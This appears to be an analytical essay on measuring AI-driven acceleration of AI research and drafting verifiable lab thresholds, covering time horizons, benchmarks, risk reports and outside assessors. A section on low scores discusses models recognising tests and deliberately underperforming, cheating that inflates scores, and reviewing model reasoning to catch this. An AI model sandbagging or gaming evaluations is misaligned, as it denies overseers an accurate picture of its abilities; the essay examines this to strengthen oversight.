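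Even the rate should be interpreted carefully, because equal multiples of human time don't add equal difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models that improved at a constant pace would appear to speed up as they moved through the 2-to-30-minute range and slow down afterwards. The best models passed that range long ago, but a baseline that includes the years when they were in it would be distorted.

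### The results of November 2026

On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports results from a new set of harder tasks. It estimates that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. The paper estimates that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. At that rate, models would reach two months of human work around the end of 2027. One critic of OpenAI's framework would halt development at that level.

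A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is shorter than the 131 days METR estimated in its January version for models since 2023, but longer than the 89 days it estimated for models since 2024. METR's estimate in the previous version was 165 days for the period since 2023. Most of the drop from 165 to 131 days came from the new mix of tasks, which lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones. Measuring acceleration with horizons therefore requires running old and new models on the same tasks.

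Models now usually match or beat the skilled people in METR's trials at coding and optimisation. They do worse when the work requires judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the designs clearly useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment and colleagues report improvement on hard-to-score tasks too, but these tasks can't be checked automatically, so a person has to spend time scoring them and the results depend on that person's opinion.

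### Saturation

A test is saturated when models score too high for it to distinguish between them. Suppose the hardest tasks in a test take eight hours, and the odds of success halve each time task length doubles, as in the example above. A model with a horizon of 64 hours would pass 89 per cent of these tasks, and one with a horizon of 128 hours would pass 94 per cent. On 31 such tasks, the much stronger model would pass one or two more, which could easily be luck.

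METR's test came close to this point in early 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current rate of doubling, that interval covers 13 months of progress. For Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. Other tests have not stayed useful any longer. Anthropic notes that models went from about 20 per cent on CORE-Bench, which tests whether they can reproduce the results of published research, to saturating it in 15 months.

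Saturation matters most to a laboratory that wants to show it is below a threshold. A low score can rule out full automation, since a model that fails easy research tasks almost certainly cannot do the whole job, but a high score can't establish it, because the job includes work that the test leaves out. Anthropic acknowledged in August that its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements in its models, so it was losing its best means of showing that it was below the threshold.

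Longer tasks make the test useful again for a while, but they take more specialist time. Having two specialists complete each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours, even if every attempt succeeds. If horizons double every 3.6 months, making every task twice as long doubles those hours and keeps the test useful for another 3.6 months.

An alternative is a score with no maximum. For each new model, Anthropic runs a test in which Claude must make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The test can still distinguish between strong models, but nobody knows how long a person would need to match the 52-fold result, or whether anyone could. Anthropic also warns that the figure depends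 on how inefficient the starting code is and does not represent a speed-up of real training.

### Designing experiments

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap closed between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

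Success in a project like this depends on both good ideas and fast coding. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two in a benchmark of eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being assessed only describes experiments and interprets the results, while a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Each attempt is limited to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a specialised AI chip, and 120 hours of wall-clock time.

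The comparison group was 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task under the same limits and with the same coding model. The baseline for each task was the best human attempt rather than the average.

The main measure, the model's multiplier, is the experimental compute an expert needs to reach a given score divided by the compute the model needs to reach it. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it would typically match 40 hours of an expert's experiments in about 17. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

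This multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. In the same attempts, the quality of the final result, regardless of the compute used, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. One likely reason for the difference is that scores rise slowly towards the end of an attempt, so a model that finds slightly better solutions can pass the expert's final score many hours sooner. The compute measure is more relevant if experiments are the bottleneck in research, but it does not show that research ability as a whole is doubling every three months.

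The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run, so it was more likely to mistake luck for progress. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions didn't either, so 40 hours may be too short for invention, or the tasks may not reward it.

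When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks to imitate research with an unclear goal, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The older Opus 4.5's multiplier fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts never tried the harder version, so the drops do not show that people would have done better. The benchmark's tasks also don't require coordinating with others or waiting long for feedback, since scoring usually takes less than ten minutes.

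If the trend did carry over to the largest laboratories, it would change forecasts considerably. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into a model by the AI Futures Project, the probability that better research taste alone could sustain ever faster progress rose from 51 to 88 per cent. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the ability to choose problems, which they did not measure, improves just as fast.

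They also applied their result to Cunningham and colleagues' condition for a self-sustaining loop, which recent AI gains had not met. With better experiments included, a fully automated laboratory would probably meet the condition. But if a third of research spending still went to people, the laboratory would not meet it once experiments took more than about 30 per cent of the budget. Laboratories probably spend more than that on experiments today, so on these assumptions the loop would not yet sustain itself.

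### Choosing the next step

Most research judgement consists of small decisions about what to try next. To test how well Claude models make these decisions, Anthropic used sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took an unhelpful detour. Anthropic gave various Claude models only the work up to that moment and had them suggest a next step. A separate Claude model, which had access to how the session turned out, judged whether the suggestion was better than what the researcher did.

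Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51 per cent of the time. In April 2026, Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

The test used only moments when Anthropic's researchers had chosen badly, so these figures don't mean that Claude has better judgement than they do. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the human choice was strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. A model that wins 64 per cent of comparisons after weak choices and 20 per cent after strong ones would win half overall only if about two thirds of the researchers' choices were weak. The test is more useful for comparing one model with the next, though a Claude judge may prefer the kind of step that Claude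 would suggest.

### Choosing the problem

Tests of larger choices show a wider gap between models and people. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. They scored the answers against the preferences of experienced researchers, using only the 92 pairs on which those researchers had strong views. They estimate that another researcher would agree with these preferences about 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 per cent of the time, which, with so few pairs, is barely distinguishable from the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

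*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals, more than 90,000 in total, with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of each field but did far worse on concrete approaches. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published but mostly failed to pick better questions.

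All three tests therefore support the same conclusion, although they use people's choices as the standard in different forms. This standard is a limitation for the strongest models, because the tests can show when a model reaches human judgement but not how far it has exceeded it. A proposal better than anything researchers thought of in 2026 would count as a miss in *IdeaTaste*, and a model that disagreed with the experts in *TASTE* might occasionally be right.

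### Scores that are too low

A model may recognise that it is being tested, for instance because the task is unusually tidy, and behave differently than it would in real work. It may also underperform deliberately, although laboratories normally assume that it is doing its best. It might do so if it had learned that high scores lead to restrictions.

Even a modest amount of deliberate failure would noticeably lower a model's measured horizon. Suppose a model with a true horizon of 27 hours deliberately fails one in five of the tasks it could have solved. On the same curve as before, its measured horizon would be about 16 hours, a difference of nearly three months of progress. If it failed only on the longest tasks, the deception would be even harder to detect, since every model fails more often on long tasks.

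Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR used AI to review the model's reasoning during tests. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) states that this helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming. The review also found many cases of cheating, which inflates scores. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR further confidence that the results were not misleading. Reviewing a model's reasoning works only while the model writes it out honestly enough for a reviewer to spot its intentions, and METR expected that more capable models would require considerable further work.

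Scores can also be too low for innocent reasons. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight tasks in *TasteVal*. Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusals as missing data, but counting them as failures would have understated both models' ability. The software around a model also affects its score. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, its estimated multiplier rose by 38 per cent, though the interval includes no gain. A laboratory that tests a model with less thinking time than its researchers give it may therefore underestimate what the model contributes to their work.

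### From test results to stages of automation

The tests can at least be arranged by how much of the research process a good result would cover.

| Test result | Stage it would suggest | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Horizons of several days on checkable tasks, and better optimisation than skilled people | AI does most of the implementation under human direction | Largely reached |
| More efficient experiments than experts design, even when the goal is unclear | AI runs whole projects that people have chosen | Reached only with clear scoring |
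| Choice of problems as good as experienced researchers', and success on open-ended projects lasting months | AI could replace the research staff | Not reached |

The last stage corresponds roughly to Anthropic's replacement route and to OpenAI's leading indicator for Critical. The AI Futures Project uses a slightly different milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher". A company reaches it when it would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human team working without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect this milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They moved the date forward because of METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace, not because of a test of what models can do.

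Even the first row is a weak guide to what happens inside a company. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that scored highest on Epoch AI's capability index. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style time horizons with figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. At the OpenAI ratio, a model with a ten-hour horizon in tests would manage only 18-minute tasks in practice.

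Naam's ratios are probably not exact, because the METR-style figures were converted from capability-index scores, and the companies may define success or task length differently. But different definitions alone are unlikely to explain a gap that large. A test can easily leave out the unclear instructions that staff give agents and the unwritten knowledge that the work depends on.

Inferring acceleration from ability is even less reliable, and it can fail in both directions. The forecasters in METR's 2025 study thought a threefold acceleration unlikely even if AI outperformed people on month-long projects. Yet METR estimated in November that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, while models still lagged behind people in choosing problems. A laboratory that had waited for its models to pass a test of that ability would have had no warning of the speedup.

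## Writing a threshold that can be checked

None of these measures gives a warning that is both early and reliable, so whoever writes a threshold has to decide in advance how a company should act on uncertain evidence. The threshold has to specify the measure, the baseline, the level, how long that level must last, how much error to allow, who decides whether the threshold has been crossed, and what happens if it has.

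### Measure, baseline and level

The best available measure is the yearly gain on a capability index, because it is closely tied to the danger and doesn't depend on how a company defines a model generation. The rule still has to specify which models count. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times once it included the latest internal models. A company that counted only its public releases could therefore appear to be under a threshold it had crossed.

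The rule also has to name the tasks that count. Anthropic's policy concerns overall capability, but METR's estimate is about well-specified tasks, as Bot Mutiny notes. An index can measure little else, so a drafter would do better to write well-specified tasks into the rule than to promise to measure overall capability.

A threshold needs to state the dates of its baseline. METR compared Anthropic's recent pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but ABC News reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly "as last year". The last months of 2025 were part of the fast period, so comparing with that year would give a smaller ratio than METR's.

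The level depends on what the threshold is supposed to prevent. Anthropic described the most acute danger, in a passage of its August risk report that Mowshowitz quotes, as effective compute growing between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year. It called a doubling of the pace a "potential early warning". If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, thousandfold growth in a year requires only about 3.1 times the usual pace, and OpenAI's fivefold pace would mean growth of about 59,000-fold. On these figures, a twofold threshold leaves some time to prepare, but by the time a fivefold threshold is reached, growth is already well inside the range that Anthropic fears.

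### Late warnings and false alarms

OpenAI's lagging indicator requires the fivefold pace to last "several months". If that means six, OpenAI would make 30 months of progress at the 2024 rate before meeting it, instead of the usual six. This assumes that the pace jumps to five times overnight, and a gradual rise would add to the total. The table shows when a company with perfect measurements would meet various rules if the pace grew by the same percentage every month, reached five times its starting rate after a year and then stayed there.

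| Rule | Months after the rise began | Progress by then, in months at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Double the pace, no minimum duration | 5 | 7 |
| Double the pace for three months | 8 | 15 |
| Double the pace for six months | 11 | 26 |
| Five times the pace for three months | 15 | 45 |
| Five times the pace for six months | 18 | 60 |

In the last row, the company makes as much progress during the gradual rise as during the six-month wait.

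Acting sooner brings more false alarms. In the earlier example, a laboratory normally gains 15 points a year on its index, and an assessor fits a line through six new models whose scores scatter by 2 points.

| Rule | Period measured | Chance of a false alarm if the pace has not changed | Chance of missing a true doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate at least 1.5 times the baseline | Six months | 6% | 6% |
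| Best estimate at least 1.5 times the baseline | Three months | 22% | 22% |
| Best estimate at least twice the baseline | Six months | 0.1% | 50% |
| Best estimate at least twice the baseline | Three months | 6% | 50% |

If a company acts only when its estimate reaches twice the baseline, it will miss a true doubling half the time, because half of all estimates fall below the true figure. To catch most doublings, it has to act at a lower estimate. But if it checked each quarter's estimate against a threshold of 1.5 times the baseline, it would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. That is tolerable if an alarm leads to an investigation, but if it leads to a halt, the company will want much stronger evidence, which takes longer to collect. The company therefore has to choose the severity of the response and the speed of the trigger together.

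### A halt at a two-month time horizon

The critic who objected in May 2026 to OpenAI's undefined generations also considers both indicators for the self-improvement threshold too permissive. The leading indicator applies only when a model already does research better than the best people, which leaves no time to act, and OpenAI offers no benchmark or method for recognising such a model. The table of delays supports the same complaint about the lagging indicator.

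The critic also objects to the clause that lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable system with weaker ones, calling it an "escape hatch". That is a little harsh, since OpenAI would still have to be more protective than the rival. But that standard isn't demanding if the rival is careless, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met it.

The last complaint is that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 listed no outside evaluator for self-improvement, the only tracked category without one. The card listed outside evaluators for biology (SecureBio and the US government's CAISI), cybersecurity (Irregular, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute) and deliberate underperformance (Apollo Research). The gap was serious because self-improvement is the category in which OpenAI's own records matter most.

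The critic proposes a halt when a model's time horizon, as measured by METR, passes two months. An independent body would decide whether it has. Two months is roughly how long a good researcher working without AI needs to write a paper that would be accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The critic concedes that the number is somewhat arbitrary and perhaps still too permissive, but thinks a concrete commitment matters more than the exact figure.

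At 40 hours a week, two months is about 347 working hours. Kinniment and colleagues put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, so it would have to double about 3.7 times to reach two months. That would take about 13 months at the current rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, or about 26 months if doubling slowed to every seven months. Even this rule needs to define "two months", because two months of calendar time, day and night, is about 1,460 hours, which models would need more than seven extra months to reach at the current rate.

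The rule is much clearer than OpenAI's. It doesn't require a baseline, a definition of a generation, or a way to separate AI's contribution from that of compute and staffing. An outside body can measure it, every company can be held to the same number, and everyone can see in advance when the threshold is approaching and prepare safeguards for it.

The rule works less well as a warning of acceleration. METR judged that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled by October 2026, when public models were still more than a year from meeting it. The critic wants a stricter rule than OpenAI's, but for Anthropic this one would be triggered well after the company's own threshold. Reliability also complicates the rule, because on the success curve used earlier, a model with a two-month horizon succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about two weeks.

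Measuring the horizon would also take about 35,000 hours of specialist labour, or 17 years of full-time work, if two specialists separately completed each of fifty 347-hour tasks. At the $150 an hour that METR paid developers in 2025, this would cost about $5 million. A large laboratory could easily afford that, but the evaluators would have to start many months before a model approached the threshold, and they would need access to unreleased models as well as public ones.

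A fixed test also changes what companies do. A company that advertises its models' horizons has a reason to train on tasks like METR's, and could reach a two-month horizon without coming much closer to automated research. Once crossing the threshold requires a halt, the company has a reason to score low. It could leave long, checkable tasks out of training while improving the model at the research its staff do, or give the model less time to think during the test. An evaluator could counter this by keeping the tasks secret, replacing them often and comparing the results with the work that agents do inside the company.

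In 2026 Field, Douglas and Krueger surveyed 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, according to Bodkin and colleagues. Some doubted that anyone could define an effective red line for it. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the intelligence explosion people worry about. The time-horizon rule has this problem because it is precise about something other than acceleration. But a vague line can also fail to track the risk, because the company has to interpret it under pressure.

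### Anthropic's decision of August 2026

Anthropic had to interpret its own threshold for the risk report published on 14 August 2026, which covers its models up to 15 July. It concluded that it had not met the threshold by either route.

For the replacement route, Anthropic had a numerical test, CoBench, which asks a model to find the root causes of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Anthropic removed the problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably, and it thinks a model that could replace the whole research staff would score about 85 per cent. Mowshowitz gives the scores as 54.8 per cent for Mythos Preview, 50.3 for Mythos 5 and 62.8 for the unreleased Model 2. Anthropic chose both the problems and the pass mark, but readers can at least follow its reasoning that Model 2 cannot yet replace the staff because it scored below 85 per cent.

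The pace route was harder to assess. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic counted the threshold as not met because it judged that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not doubled the pace. Anthropic said it was less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests had saturated.

The private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR also had access to this version, and calculated from its data that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought it would have been more informative to describe the result as about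 two than as less than two.

No available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the verdict depended on how sure Anthropic had to be of the doubling. Its policy does not specify this and requires only that AI's role in a doubling be plausible. If a plausible doubling were enough, Anthropic would have met that part of the threshold in August. If the best estimate had to reach 2, Anthropic fell just short. If the whole confidence interval had to lie above 2, Anthropic was far from meeting that standard, and METR's later estimate of 1.9 would not have met it either.

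Anthropic's reading was defensible, but readers of the public report could not see how close the decision was. METR (2026) had accepted the February report's verdict but found the evidence for it inadequate. This time METR thought the mid-July models might already have crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that in early November Anthropic amended its prospectus to warn that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met. If the models crossed it in mid-July, the declaration came almost four months late, which at double the pace is nearly eight months of ordinary progress.

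### When the wording moves

Mowshowitz no longer takes such thresholds literally. If a model crosses the line but seems harmless, Mowshowitz expects the company to change the line or otherwise ignore it. If a model is below the line but obviously dangerous, the company will probably act as though it had crossed. A threshold that a company follows only when it agrees with the result does little to bind the company. Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes relax a rule, but wants a much higher bar for doing so when a model is about to reach the threshold.

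The August report contains an example involving weapons. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote that its models might provide significant uplift to relevant threat actors but did not meet the new threshold.

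The acceleration threshold has a similar history. In April, Anthropic chose to measure the pace of progress rather than researchers' productivity, the same month it reported that staff felt about four times as productive with Mythos Preview. It changed the baseline in July, five weeks before the August report. It had reasonable grounds for the change, since the old wording was ambiguous and an ordinary burst of discovery could have met the threshold. Mowshowitz found the new wording harder to parse but "fine". In November, Anthropic declared the threshold met without rewriting it first, which counts against the prediction. However, the declaration required little of the company, since meeting the threshold mostly committed it to work it had already planned.

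A drafter can allow revisions without letting them decide a pending case. For six months after any change, the company could apply both the old and new wording and publish both verdicts. This would let readers see when a revision had produced a more convenient verdict, without hindering changes that improve the wording.

### Other triggers

Combining several indicators can reduce both false alarms and missed accelerations. In the three-month example, one indicator with a threshold of 1.5 times the baseline gives a false alarm 22 per cent of the time and misses a doubling equally often. If a company uses three independent indicators that are equally accurate and requires two of them to cross the threshold, both rates fall to about 12 per cent. The true gain would be smaller because real indicators are not independent. Capability indices and time horizons, for example, both contain many coding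 tasks. Indicators can also give very different results. Model 2 scored only about 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's index, about a month's progress, but 12.5 percentage points higher on CoBench. A company has to decide beforehand how to handle such a case, because otherwise it could choose whichever result it prefers.

The same evidence can trigger an investigation earlier, at a lower level. In the gradual rise described above, the pace would reach 1.5 times the baseline after three months and twice the baseline after five. The two months in between are enough to interview the people behind recent advances and collect compute and staffing records, but not to build new security systems.

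Limits on inputs do not require measuring the pace of research. Bodkin and colleagues cite a proposal by Lifland and colleagues to cap the compute that companies use for capabilities research. Compute is much easier to count than capability, but a cap does not stop companies from finding better methods. If compute and efficiency each normally grow threefold a year, freezing compute halves the pace on a log scale. If AI then makes efficiency improve three times as fast, effective compute grows 27-fold in a year, which is one and a half times the old pace, even though every company has stayed within the cap. Companies would also have to count the compute used for capabilities research separately from the compute used for safety research, which is difficult because much of the work serves both.

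Lifland and colleagues also propose a mandatory wait before a new model may do AI research, and Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait. An auditor could check compliance from usage logs. A 14-day wait takes up about an eighth of the time between models if a new one arrives every four months, and almost half if one arrives every month, so the rule automatically becomes stricter as progress speeds up. Its weakness is the definition of a new model, because a company could avoid the wait by repeatedly updating one model in small steps.

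Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether people understand the research they are responsible for. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as a change to the training method, and question the team behind it without letting them use AI. The audit resembles the oral defence of a doctoral thesis. The team must thoroughly understand the design, the code's behaviour and the process, and be familiar with the findings. They don't have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, since the whole field struggles to explain this.

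If the team fails, it stops developing that work, and the company holds back any release that depends on it until the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the unit loses its permission to release anything and has to withdraw affected releases. Auditors need to check only a sample, because if teams do not understand 5 per cent of their work, 30 random audits have a 79 per cent chance of finding at least one case.

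This trigger needs no baseline or attribution. It would slow research when people could no longer follow it, and that loss of understanding is a large part of the danger. But the trigger does not measure speed, so a company with many capable researchers could pass every audit while its models improved at five times the old pace. It is best used alongside a pace threshold, particularly since Bodkin and colleagues offer a design but no results from a laboratory that has tried it.

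### What outside assessors can check

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is the best evidence of how much access helps. For its assessment of acceleration, METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny. They held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mainly for data analysis. A passage from METR that Mowshowitz quotes lists what the company provided:

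- data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, with the compute used for each
- benchmark scores for internal models
- analyses of how much AI speeds up the work
- forecasts of a future model's results

METR also saw figures on headcount and AI use. This covers most of what an assessor needs to separate AI's contribution from those of compute and staffing.

Other reviews have had access to much less information. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic had engaged the reviewers before it announced new terms on 15 October. Under those terms, six METR staff have access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot block a report.

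With this kind of access, an assessor can check whether a company has left out models, chosen a flattering baseline or published a more confident verdict than its private one. Access does not remove the uncertainty in the measurement. After eleven weeks, METR still thought the true acceleration could be near 1.3 or near 3. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure what to make of it. Outside readers have to take more on trust because of the redactions, which extended to the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

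In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. This answers much of the May critique, at least if one of those scopes covers self-improvement. To check the lagging indicator, an assessor would need several years of records on models, compute and staffing, not just access to a new model for testing.

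A threshold can require the verdict to be public even when the evidence is not. For each condition, the assessor could state whether the company has met it, has not met it, or has too little data to tell, and the company would not be allowed to redact that answer. A second assessor could see the full evidence and publish any disagreement. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can already demand an outside review of a risk report, but by August it had not done so.

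### A sample threshold

The following rule sets a pace threshold and an earlier level at which to investigate. Its numbers suit the example laboratory, which adds about six models to its index every six months. A company with fewer models would need longer periods.

1. The company measures progress by the slope of a capability index. The index covers every model that staff have used for research for at least seven days, whether or not the company has released it. An outside assessor chooses at least half of the tests, and all scores in a comparison come from the same version of the index. *Weak point: the index mostly measures well-specified tasks, and equal steps on it need not be equally dangerous.*
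2. The baseline is the company's own slope from March 2024 to October 2025. The assessor also publishes the ratio for the best models from any company. *Weak point: a company that is only catching up can meet the threshold.*
3. The company meets the investigation level if its slope over the last six months is at least 1.5 times the baseline, or if AI leads half of the work on a fixed list of research tasks. *Weak point: about one check in sixteen will give a false alarm on the slope alone, and a lenient judge can raise the share of tasks that AI leads.*
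4. The company meets the full level if its slope is at least twice the baseline over six months, or three times over three months, unless the assessor finds that AI probably caused less than half of the increase. *Weak point: a true doubling will produce an estimate below 2 about half the time, and nobody has a precise method of attribution.*
5. The assessor publishes the best estimate with a 95 per cent interval. If the interval includes both an unchanged pace and a doubled one, the company follows the rules for the investigation level. *Weak point: a company that makes few models could stay at that level indefinitely.*
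6. The assessor takes no money from the company and sees its records of compute, staffing and major improvements. It rules on both levels within 30 days of the end of each quarter. The company may redact evidence but not the ruling, the estimate or the interval. *Weak point: someone else has to pay, few organisations could do the work, and at double the pace 30 days brings two months of ordinary progress.*
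7. At the investigation level, the company waits 30 days before using any new model for capabilities research, and gives the assessor an analysis of the causes within 60 days. At the full level, it starts no training run larger than its largest so far, and puts no new model to work on capabilities research, until the assessor confirms that the safeguards listed in an annex are in place. *Weak point: research with existing models continues, and the annex is the hardest part to write.*
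8. The company may relax these measures because of a competitor only after the assessor has confirmed that the competitor has a comparable model with weaker safeguards. *Weak point: the assessor may have no access to the competitor.*
9. For six months after any change to this rule, the company applies both the old version and the new one, publishes both verdicts and follows the stricter. *Weak point: unless a law or contract makes the rule binding, the company can abolish this clause too.*

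In the gradual rise described earlier, the company would reach the investigation level after about six months and the full level after about eight. By then it would have made progress that would ordinarily take 14 months. The three-month test in the fourth clause is for sudden jumps, and would almost always detect a fivefold pace. If METR's estimate of 1.9 held for the most recent six months, Anthropic would be at the investigation level and just short of the full one.
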